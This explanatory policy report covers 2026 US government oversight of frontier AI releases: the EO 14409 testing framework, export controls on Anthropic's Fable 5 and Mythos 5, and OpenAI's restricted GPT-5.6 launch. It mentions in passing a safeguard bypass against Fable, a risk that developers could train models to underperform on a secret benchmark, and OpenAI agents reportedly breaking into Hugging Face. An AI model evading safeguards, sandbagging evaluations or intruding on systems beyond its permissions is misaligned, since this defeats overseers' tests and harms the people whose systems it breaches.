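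A senior US official said the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. That is a sensible reason for the United States to test first if a new model can find flaws in American networks. But if a company has a fixed launch date, a longer American review may leave the British institute little or no time to test. The public would then lose the findings of the better-funded institute when the American one had already stopped reporting its own.

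It is unclear how consistently the policy applied. The official said it covered "every new frontier model that comes out". Yet Henry de Zoete, the UK institute's director, told a parliamentary committee that his staff had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Both statements can be true only if US testers had seen Astra first. De Zoete also acknowledged that the institute had no access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, which the company said was available only to a set of US organisations. Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that Anthropic had declined twice in a month to submit a model for testing.

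None of the reports mentions a law that would have required the companies to comply. But earlier in the year the government had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, which would include most of the UK institute's staff. So if the companies had refused, the government might have issued a binding order.

The administration then appears to have reversed the request. The Telegraph reported the reversal on 11 October and said American developers could again give the British government early access. Reuters relayed the story in *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*, but spokespeople for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment. Both the request and its reversal became public through newspaper reports, so other developers had to guess whether the same expectations applied to them.

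## The June 2026 executive order and its unpublished testing framework

CAISI's agreements cover several kinds of risk. In June 2026 President Trump set up another voluntary route for early government access to models. It focuses on hacking and gives a leading role to the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency.

### From Mythos to a signed order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that was unusually good at finding flaws in software. The company restricted access because the model might also exploit those flaws, according to MeriTalk's *White House Weighs Safety Reviews for Frontier AI Models*. Another developer might release a similar model without restricting access.

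By early May the White House was considering an executive order that would give the government a formal role in vetting new models. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), relaying a New York Times report, described a formal government review as one option. Some officials preferred a system in which the government saw each new model first but could not block its release, and the order Trump eventually signed is close to that.

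On 6 May, Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, suggested that models which might create vulnerabilities should be "released to the wild after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve a new drug before its maker can sell it, so Hassett was describing preclearance with the burden of proof on the developer. The White House, however, denied conducting oversight of AI models in a social media post quoted in King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*, and called such oversight an overreach that would chill free speech and innovation.

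The draft order was much milder than Hassett's remark suggested. Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* reproduces the leaked text, which invited developers to give the government access for up to 90 days and said it imposed no mandatory licensing. This contradicts The Next Web's *Trump signs downsized AI executive order*, which described the 90-day review as mandatory.

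Trump was due to sign the draft on 21 May but called off the ceremony that day. Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) reports that, according to some of its sources, several chief executives could not attend. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to endanger the country's lead over China. According to Gizmodo, Politico reported that David Sacks had taken the industry's concerns to Trump the night before. Sacks had left his post as White House AI adviser in March but still co-chaired a presidential advisory council. He argued that companies were already cooperating, that a federal review could slow them down, and that a voluntary scheme might become mandatory. Steve Bannon, a longtime Trump ally, and more than 60 other conservative leaders had urged Trump to sign.

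On 2 June Trump signed a revised version in private. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, found two notable changes. The maximum period of government access fell from 90 days to 30, although some industry officials had wanted 14. The order also added the Secretary of Commerce to the list of officials to consult, whereas the draft had skipped the Secretary and named the director of NIST. Sean Cooksey, a BGR director and former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, wrote that Sacks may have won the battle over the delay but had "lost the war", because Trump signed practically the same document.

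### What section 3 sets up

Section 3 of the order, as printed in the Federal Register, gave three departments 60 days to create a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework. The departments were the Treasury, the Pentagon acting through the NSA, and Homeland Security acting through its cybersecurity agency, CISA.

Section 3(a) of the order requires officials to develop a classified way to measure the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, and to set the threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The definition depends only on these capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not be covered, although CAISI could still test it under its own agreements. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026), a law firm's summary, contrasts this secret process with the EU's AI Act,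 whose criteria for classifying AI systems are public.

Section 3(a) also covers designation, leaving "such a determination" to the director of the NSA, who must consult several other officials. The phrase directly follows the instruction to set the threshold, so on a strict reading the director only decides where the threshold falls. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) takes it to cover the decision on each model too, which is more practical because someone has to apply the threshold. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points out that the director runs an intelligence agency, not a civilian regulator. An intelligence agency may want to use a model's hacking abilities as well as guard against them. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Abandons FDA for AI Proposal* argues that a model has not passed a safety review just because the NSA studied it before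 release.

Under section 3(b), developers "would be able to" ask whether a model under development meets the definition and give the government access to a covered model. They are not required to do either. If a developer does not participate, officials will usually be unable to run the benchmark before launch.

A participating developer can give access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". King & Spalding and several news reports describe this as the 30 days before public release, which Just Security calls a mistake. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* (2026) explains that a public launch typically follows the partner phase, so ordinary customers can wait longer than 30 days for the model.

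The order sets no limit on how long the partner phase may last. Just Security warns that a model could remain available only to the government and a few favoured firms indefinitely. The developer would have to agree, however, and a company that has spent billions of dollars on a model has a strong reason to sell it widely.

Under section 3(b), developers can also work with the government to select the partners that get early access. The aim is to let defenders find and repair flaws before attackers can use the same model. Elsewhere the order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as organisations that might benefit. But it does not define a trusted partner, list criteria for choosing one, or explain what happens if the company and the government disagree. The law firm A&O Shearman has advised companies to approach agencies early to be well placed for selection.

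### What the disclaimer does

Section 3(c) provides that "[n]othing in this section shall be construed to authorize" mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirements for new AI models. An official therefore cannot cite the benchmark or the framework as authority to make developers wait for approval. Because the clause only governs how section 3 is interpreted, it does not forbid an official from using any power to require approval that already exists under another law.

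Suppose an office's parking memo for visitors states that nothing in it authorizes anyone to use the loading bay. A visitor cannot rely on the memo to park there, but a delivery driver can still park there if their contract allows it.

The order's general provisions support this reading. Under section 5(a), nothing in the order, including the disclaimer, impairs authority that the law grants to a department or agency. The Commerce Department therefore kept its power over exports, and ten days later it used that power to restrict two of Anthropic's models.

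Section 5(c) adds that the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the United States. To win a lawsuit, a company would have to show that officials had exceeded a statute, failed to follow a required procedure or violated the Constitution, not merely that they had ignored section 3(c). Trump could also remove the disclaimer by signing another order.

The order only declines to authorize a new licensing regime, but several accounts claim it does more. According to NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026), Sacks wrote that the order "expressly forbids" such a regime. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* claims that the order "slams the door" on an FDA for AI, but Congress could still create one, and the order does not stop an agency from using powers it already has. The Washington Times (2026) was closer in reporting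 that the order prohibits interpreting it as a licensing requirement.

Some summaries also leave out the words "in this section", including the fact sheet the White House published with the order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. This is a smaller error, because the other sections deal with matters such as federal cyber defence, hiring and criminal prosecutions, and would make a poor basis for a licensing regime.

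*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, calls the later export controls a "stark contradiction" of the order. The controls did not legally contradict it, because Commerce relied on a separate power that section 5(a) had preserved. The criticism is fairer as a comment on policy, since a developer that heard on 2 June that the government would not require preclearance had good reason to be surprised by the controls on 12 June.

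Trump gave up very little by including the disclaimer. Just Security notes that the order cites no statute and that courts would quickly block a permit system without one, and *Youngstown* suggests the same. The benchmark could matter more in the long run. The NYU centre argues that a mandatory regime would need a government test of when a model becomes dangerous, and Congress could one day attach a legal duty to this one.

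### The August framework

A White House official told Semafor that officials had finished the framework by the 1 August deadline (*White House silent on public release of its AI framework*). On 4 August they presented it to staff from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. The industry had already sent back changes to a draft, but officials did not let anyone at the meeting scan or photograph the final document. Axios reported in September that the companies were essentially relying on memory. Most public information about the framework comes from unnamed people who spoke to reporters.

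Those people told Axios that the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model (one whose weights the developer keeps private) that has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". One source said in September that the government was in effect telling companies they would know when they were making a frontier model.

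This definition is hard to reconcile with the order, which covers models based only on their cyber capabilities. The classified benchmark may set a more exact threshold. If so, a company without security-cleared staff may be unable to check how officials applied it.

Officials encouraged companies to submit models for review when they were nearly ready for release, instead of submitting early versions. People from several parts of the administration would take part, with no single office in charge. During the 30 days, the model would stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it, and employees would have limited access. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, takes this to mean the developer's own employees. If she is right, the rule could slow down a company that uses its newest model to write code. It would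 also reduce the risk of accidents with unreleased models, such as the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face.

The framework has no process for companies to publicly report incidents their models cause before release. In September, Axios reported that its sources still did not know how a company should approach the government or who would review its model. A White House official said only that work with the industry to implement the framework was continuing.

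The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026). The White House does not appear to have released it or announced any change to it by early December.

### The exemption for open-weight models

Three people familiar with the framework said it leaves out open-weight models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*). The Wall Street Journal described this as an exemption for American open models, but other accounts do not mention nationality. The exemption affects who can use the voluntary process. It removes no legal obligation, because developers had no duty to submit their models.

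According to Axios, the framework also states that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after their release. This assurance is modest because the reported wording does not cover models before release.

Dahlkamp and colleagues note that open models do not yet match the most advanced American closed ones, so there may be less reason to review them. Leaving them out would also put fewer obstacles in front of American firms that are trying to catch up. Chinese developers of open models were unlikely to volunteer for an American review. Joseph Hoefer of Monument Advocacy, a lobbying firm, said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that this "was never going to be the right tool" for models such as Moonshot's Kimi K3.

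The exemption is harder to defend for an open model that can hack as well as the best closed models. Its developer cannot withdraw it after release, so testing it beforehand matters more.

Some companies that work with open models are uneasy about the exemption too. They told Nolan they were unsure whether they could submit a model voluntarily, and some argue that customers may prefer closed models that look "government-approved". On 4 August officials told the industry they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026).

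### The dispute over secrecy

The White House has not explained why it is keeping the framework private. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, wrote that it was unclear whether the reason was national security, a wish to avoid outside advice or something else. The order requires the benchmarking process to be classified, but does not require the framework to be kept secret.

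There are good reasons to keep the benchmark secret. Publishing it would let foreign governments learn which kinds of attack American officials expect AI to carry out. Developers could also train a model to do badly on the questions to keep it below the threshold. Companies also need to know that officials will protect their trade secrets.

These reasons are much weaker when applied to the procedure. A foreign spy would gain little from learning which office receives applications, how long a review takes or how a company can dispute a designation.

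Critics of the secrecy come from across the political spectrum. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision not to publish the framework "baffling". Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants stronger federal rules on AI, compared the framework to a rulebook for protecting the public and said it could not work if only technology companies knew what was in it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, feared a "de facto licensing regime" more arbitrary than anything the Biden administration had produced. Lori Trahan, a member of Congress who has co-sponsored a bill on frontier models, wants a civilian agency to do the work, "where it can be seen and questioned".

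Secrecy may also distort competition. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, argues that secrecy favours large companies because they have read the rules and most open-source developers have not. Forlini reports that some smaller companies also attended the August meeting, but firms that officials did not brief must decide whether to join the scheme without being able to read its terms. Even in participating companies, many employees may not know how the review works. A critic quoted in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* objected that most AI lab staff lack security clearances.

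The Center for American Progress worries about political abuse. It gives the hypothetical example of an administration that secretly accepts the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and rejects the Democratic National Committee. The think tank offers no evidence that anything like this has happened, but if it did, outsiders would have no published criteria for judging the decision. Publishing the procedure and the criteria for partners, while keeping the test itself classified, would answer most of these objections with little harm to security.

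### A launch planned for March 2027

Suppose a developer has a closed model with strong hacking abilities. It plans to release the model to trusted partners on 1 March 2027 and to the public on 1 April.

Under the order, government access would begin on 30 January at the earliest, thirty days before 1 March. It could have begun on 1 December 2026 under the May draft. The developer can ask whether its model is covered before access begins, because officials can decide this while a model is still under development. The developer can also give access later or not take part at all. If it waits until 15 February, the testers get 14 days.

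The developer gives access on 30 January. On 22 February the testers report that the model can break into a widely used type of server, and they ask the company to wait until the server's manufacturer has issued a fix. The signed order has no procedure for this situation. The Daily Signal's *Trump AI Executive Order Will Likely Punt on Security Concerns* (2026) had reported in May that the order would postpone the question of what to do if vetting found a problem.

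The company can lawfully postpone the release, strengthen the model's safeguards, or give the model first to the server's manufacturer alone, which can use it to find and repair the flaw. It can also reject the advice and release the model to its partners on 1 March and to the public on 1 April, as planned. That would not breach EO 14409, which provides no penalty and no way for officials to ask a court for more time. The company would still have to obey other laws and honor any contract with the government.

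The answer changes if officials use a binding power. Suppose that on 25 February the Commerce Department orders the company to obtain an export licence before it lets any foreign national use the model. The company must then comply or challenge the order in court, and section 3(c) would not be a defence. It may have to exclude partners with foreign staff and may be unable to open the model to the public on 1 April. When the company handed over the model on 30 January, it could not have known whether an objection from the testers would remain advice or lead to an order like this.

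## The export-control order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, ten days after President Trump signed EO 14409, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before letting foreign nationals use its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Customers had been using both models for three days, so the order restricted models already in use rather than refusing permission to launch them.

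### Launch, shutdown and return

Anthropic released the models on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners, for defending computer systems.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. In it, he threatened criminal and civil penalties if Anthropic gave foreign nationals access to the models without a licence, according to a Bloomberg report carried in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The restriction applied worldwide, including to foreign nationals living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff.

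Americans could still lawfully use both models, but the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected to the recall of a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". Foreign governments also lost access. The EU had been offered Mythos only days earlier, after weeks of negotiation, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

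On 26 June, Lutnick partly lifted the licence requirement, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). In a letter, he exempted Mythos 5 for organisations listed in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The requirement still applied to Fable 5, and to Mythos 5 for other foreign users. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, therefore came back first, although only for users the government had accepted.

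On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 to users around the world on 1 July.

### The disputed trigger

The government acted after researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, reported a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. Officials and Anthropic disagree about how serious the bypass was.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports the government's side as described by David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. Sacks said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. He also said that the bypass gave users something close to a cyber weapon and that export controls were a last resort.

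Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow. The company tested several older, less capable models and reported that they could find the same software flaws. In its 12 June statement, Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of the problem.

Officials may have had another reason for the order. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a report that they also feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. The report rests on a single source, and Anthropic says nobody raised the issue with the company. If true, the report would explain why Lutnick used a law about foreign access to deal with what looked like a product fault.

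### From the 2018 Act to a letter

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the Commerce Department's main authority over exports of "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security applies the Act through the Export Administration Regulations, which cover software and technical information as well as physical goods.

Commerce can restrict exports by publishing a rule that applies to every exporter. It can also privately notify one company, through an is-informed letter, that a specified export now needs a licence. The letter takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that usually comes before a new regulation.

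Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The letter to Anthropic covered every foreign national in the world, a scope Just Security called unprecedented.

Lutnick cited two legal provisions, which the law firm behind Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) examined:

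- **50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1)**, part of the 2018 Act, authorises interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security.
- **Section 744.22(b) of the regulations** lets the bureau require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence agencies in certain countries, including China and Russia.

Both provisions raise problems. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), four members of the House asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process they said section 4817(b)(2)(B) requires and, if not, what allowed it to skip that process.

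The military intelligence provision fits only part of the order, because a rule about Russian or Chinese military intelligence does not seem to justify cutting off a programmer in Canada. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the government some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but it found no precedent for using that worry to require a licence for every foreign person, regardless of country.

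The order could apply inside the United States because of the deemed-export rule. If an engineer in Texas shows controlled chip designs to a French colleague in the same office, the law treats this as an export to France. The rule does not cover US citizens or lawful permanent residents, but covers many people on work visas, including some of the researchers Anthropic needed to repair its safeguards.

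### Model weights and remote queries

A deemed export happens only when someone releases "technology" or source code to a foreign person. The main legal dispute is whether someone who sends Fable a question receives either.

Model weights are the easier case for export controls, because whoever holds them can run the model. If Anthropic sent Fable's weights to a laboratory in Paris, it would be sending the technology itself abroad. Rozenshtein calls weights the "cleanest fit." The same reasoning would cover foreign employees who work directly with the weights in Anthropic's offices.

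An ordinary customer who sends Fable a question receives an answer, but not the model's weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that treating this exchange as a release is "a considerable stretch". In a 2016 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security explained that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology.

The bureau's earlier advice also helps the critics' case. The bureau published three opinions, in 2009, 2011 and 2014, that cloud computing companies have relied on. According to Mayer Brown's summary of them, remote use of software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. The opinions were still on the bureau's website in June 2026.

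In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. Critics infer from the bill that Commerce lacks this power today. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about a power an agency may already have.

Commerce has two possible replies. The first relies on distillation, in which a developer sends a model a huge number of questions and uses the answers to train its own. Enough answers may eventually reveal the technology behind the original model, and Anthropic itself has warned that Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek distill its models. But the regulations already deal with a similar problem in ordinary software. Harvard Law Review points out that they exclude object code, the version of a program that a computer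 runs, from the rule on deemed exports, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

Commerce could also argue that some of the answers are controlled "technology", which the regulations define to include information needed to develop or use a controlled item. If a foreign user got instructions from Fable for building a controlled hacking tool, those instructions might qualify, wherever the weights were. Rozenshtein finds this arguable. The argument would support a control on dangerous answers, but Lutnick's letter covered the models as a whole, so it also blocked harmless uses, such as a foreign student getting help with an essay. To defend a control that broad, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably separate dangerous requests from harmless ones.

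The argument against treating every query as an export is stronger than either reply. The order would have a much firmer legal basis if it had covered only the model weights, but then it would not have cut off public access to Fable.

### The 2025 rule on weights

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department published the AI Diffusion Rule, which put some model weights on the list of export-controlled items. In May 2025 the Trump administration stopped enforcing the rule and announced that it would rescind it, saying the rule would have "stifled American innovation".

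Commerce therefore had no list entry in force covering the weights of Fable or Mythos when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. Keeping the 2025 rule would not have settled the dispute, because it covered weights rather than access to a running model.

Sanctions law is another possible legal basis for the order. The Treasury already uses the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to bar American companies from supplying certain cloud services to Russia. But the Act exempts "informational materials", and according to Harvard Law Review, it is an even weaker basis for the order than export law.

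### Export control as product safety

Critics also object that Commerce used its export powers to address product safety. Export law restricts items based on who receives them and what they might do with them abroad. An American criminal could use Fable to attack an American bank without exporting anything, and the order did not prohibit that. Americans lost access to Fable only because Anthropic could not distinguish them from other users.

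R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only with physical chokepoints, such as inventories with serial numbers. This may be true of enforcement, but export law has covered software and technical data for decades. A company that keeps a model on its own servers also has a chokepoint of a kind, as Anthropic showed when it switched off both models within hours.

Defenders of the order stress that the government has broad authority and may need to act fast. Writing as an export lawyer in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless finds the government's case persuasive. He argues that if officials believe foreigners can use a bypass to reach dangerous capabilities, the cautious course is to stop the deemed export first and settle the technical questions afterwards. If the government waits for proof, someone may use or copy the capability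 before it acts.

This is a good argument for a short emergency suspension, but a weaker one for keeping Fable offline for more than two weeks with no published test for its return. It also depends on treating a query as a deemed export, which is the point in dispute.

The seriousness of the bypass depends on what officials compare it with. Anthropic argued that export controls achieve little when other available models can do the same thing. Hoefer contrasts this with restricting any model that has a sensitive capability, however common that capability is. He thinks officials may drift towards this broader approach because it is easier to administer, since they would need to know what only one model can do, not every competing model in the world. The broader approach could also cover nearly every frontier model. Commerce has not said which approach it took.

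### Under Secretary Kessler's testimony

In July Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing that other departments had not reviewed the order and did not need to, S&P Global (2026) reported. The departments of State, Defense and Energy review export licence applications, but they do not have to approve an is-informed letter. Commerce could therefore impose the requirement on Anthropic with fewer checks than a licence application from the company would have faced.

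Kessler would not confirm a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House before the letter. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, but on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said the assessment was the job of CAISI, another part of the department.

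His answer seems to conflict with Anthropic's statement that CAISI researchers tested its safeguards before and after the repair and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". They could both be right if CAISI judged the model dangerous but its safeguards good. CAISI has not published its findings, so outsiders cannot tell whether the government's evaluators supported the decision.

Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government was increasingly making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Kessler expected more rules on frontier releases but said he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

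### What Anthropic agreed to

Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to stop the bypass Amazon had found. The company says the classifier blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. It also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding, and Fable passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

On 30 June the company published four broader commitments:

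- **Access before release.** It will give the government expanded early access to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards. Anthropic staff will work with the evaluators.
- **Information.** It will investigate serious bypasses and patterns of misuse quickly, tell the government about them, and share its reports on threats before publishing them.
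- **Resources.** It will set up teams for joint research and provide computing power for government testing.
- **Common standards.** It will work with the government and other developers on a voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

Anthropic had already been testing models with the government for nearly two years, so some of this was an expansion of existing work. But the company now had more to lose by stopping, because Lutnick's letter of 30 June reserved the right to reconsider and to reimpose a licence requirement if circumstances changed or "should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty*, by the law firm Spencer Fane, quotes this passage and says the specific terms of those commitments remain undisclosed. It is therefore unclear how closely they match the four that Anthropic published, or exactly what would count as a breach.

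Breaking a promise to Commerce would not by itself be an export offence, and Commerce would still need grounds under the 2018 Act to impose a new licence requirement. But Anthropic has seen how quickly the department can impose one, which gives it a strong reason to treat the commitments as binding.

In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic supported letting the government block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It said the order did not meet that standard.

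Relations had improved by September, when Lutnick said the administration trusted the company. "They've done what we asked," he told Axios (*Lutnick*, 2026).

### Lutnick's use of the word "approve"

When the controls ended, Lutnick posted that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", CNA reported. The word "approve" fits a licensing regime and is hard to reconcile with the White House official's statement that the White House does not provide approvals for AI releases.

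Commerce lifted the controls on Fable rather than issuing a permit, so "approve" was legally the wrong word. In a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick said that the controls "are withdrawn" and that Anthropic no longer needed a licence. Anthropic could then offer Fable to foreigners without anyone's consent, as it had before 12 June.

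The word was a fair description of the previous 18 days, though. Fable returned to the market when the Commerce Secretary was satisfied with it, and he had published no standard or deadline for his decision.

Mythos 5 remained under looser control. Anthropic said on 30 June that it was still coordinating with the government on which other Glasswing partners, American and foreign, could have access. The licence requirement no longer applied by then, so the company was consulting officials by agreement.

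### An order before launch

Lutnick used the power after a release, but neither of the two provisions he cited appears to require that the model already be on sale. An is-informed letter applies to future exports, so Commerce could send one on the day a developer finishes training a model. The developer would then need a licence before offering the model to foreign users.

When Kessler testified, Ami Bera, a Democratic member of the committee, asked him whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward under the voluntary scheme in EO 14409. According to S&P Global, Kessler answered that the bureau could restrict the spread of a model if its developer ignored the scheme, and that the industry now knew this. The disclaimer in EO 14409 would not prevent such a restriction, because it leaves export powers intact.

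A letter sent before launch would be easier to defend legally in one respect. At that stage, mostly the developer's own staff have access to the model, and some handle the weights directly. Commerce could plausibly require a licence for the foreign nationals among them, which might delay the launch by taking researchers off the project. Harvard Law Review considers the regulations' exception for widely disseminated software a plausible defence for Anthropic, but a developer could hardly use it for a model nobody outside the company had seen.

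A developer that planned to keep the weights on its own servers could make the same argument about queries before a launch as after it, that it would not be exporting anything. But to test that argument, it would have to launch and risk criminal penalties, or sue first and wait for a ruling.

Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could also regulate the whole industry at once by identifying the technical features that concern it and placing models with those features in 0Y521, a temporary category on the control list. Developers would then know in advance whether they needed a licence. For any covered model meant for customers worldwide, such a control on access would in effect require government permission before release.

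### A release limited to Americans

A release limited to US citizens and permanent residents inside the United States should fall outside export-control law, because the developer would send nothing abroad and release nothing to a foreign person. An order like the one Anthropic received would not apply, and the developer could launch without a licence.

Few developers would find this easy. Suppose a bank in Chicago wants to give a model to its 300 programmers, 40 of whom are on work visas. The developer would need a licence to serve those 40. Without one, the bank would have to keep them off the system or choose another product. The developer would also have to check the status of every individual subscriber and keep its own foreign employees away from the model.

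Anthropic had no such checks on 12 June, so an order about foreigners shut out Americans too. A developer that already had them could keep serving Americans under a similar order, though it would lose its foreign customers. Export law therefore lets the government stop a worldwide launch, but does not give it a general power to forbid a model's release in the United States.

### The lawsuit over the order

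No court appears to have ruled on whether the order was lawful. Anthropic complied and did not sue, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, filed a complaint in federal court in Washington on 23 June. The San Jose company, which makes software for lawyers, employs Canadian developers who work from Canada, and it described the harm to its business as "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

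Legion argued that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act and that no existing export classification covers access to AI models in the cloud. It asked the judge to set the order aside. A week later Lutnick withdrew the controls, so the government can now argue that the court has nothing left to decide. Legion could answer that Lutnick reserved the right to bring the controls back.

Anthropic has won a ruling against the government in a different dispute, over the Pentagon's decision to label the company a supply chain risk after it refused to let the military use Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. In August a federal judge called the Pentagon's measures "illegal and baseless" (Michigan Public, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). The judge did not decide whether Commerce can require a licence before a foreigner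 uses a model.

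## GPT-5.6 and later launches: delay at the government's request

On 26 June 2026, two weeks after the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic, OpenAI launched its GPT-5.6 models to about 20 companies instead of the public because the White House had asked it to hold back. The government does not appear to have issued a legal order. Nobody involved has cited a statute, licence requirement or penalty, and OpenAI described its own situation as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's, according to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026).

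### From the request to the public launch

Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, held meetings at the White House in early June. OpenAI was working with the administration on the release before Anthropic took its models offline on 12 June, so the talks cannot have begun out of fear of a similar order.

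The National Cyber Director's office and the White House science office both asked OpenAI to limit the launch. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* called it the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. On 24 June Altman also spoke to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. A source said Lutnick wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model.

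Quartz (2026) reported that Altman told his staff the government was approving access "customer by customer". OpenAI's public wording was milder. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) refers to trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". The company also said that it shared names and the government gave feedback, which could mean anything from a comment to a veto. Altman had some reason to stress the government's part when explaining a delay to his staff, but Axios also reported that the government had approved the participating companies.

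OpenAI might have limited the release to some extent anyway. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol, the most powerful of the three GPT-5.6 models, found bugs and some building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI wrote that benchmarks cannot capture every way people may use a model, and cited this uncertainty as one reason for a phased release. Yet the Center for American Progress notes that Altman posted that the company had been planning an "open access launch". Axios reported that OpenAI knew it might need to stagger the release but had not expected the government to approve each customer. OpenAI probably had its own reasons for some caution, but the government was responsible for how strict the limits were.

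During the preview, customers could use the models through OpenAI's programming interface and its coding tool, Codex, but not in ChatGPT. OpenAI said such a process should not become the "long-term default" because it kept the best tools from users and cyber defenders. It went along with the request because it thought this was the surest way to a broad release within weeks.

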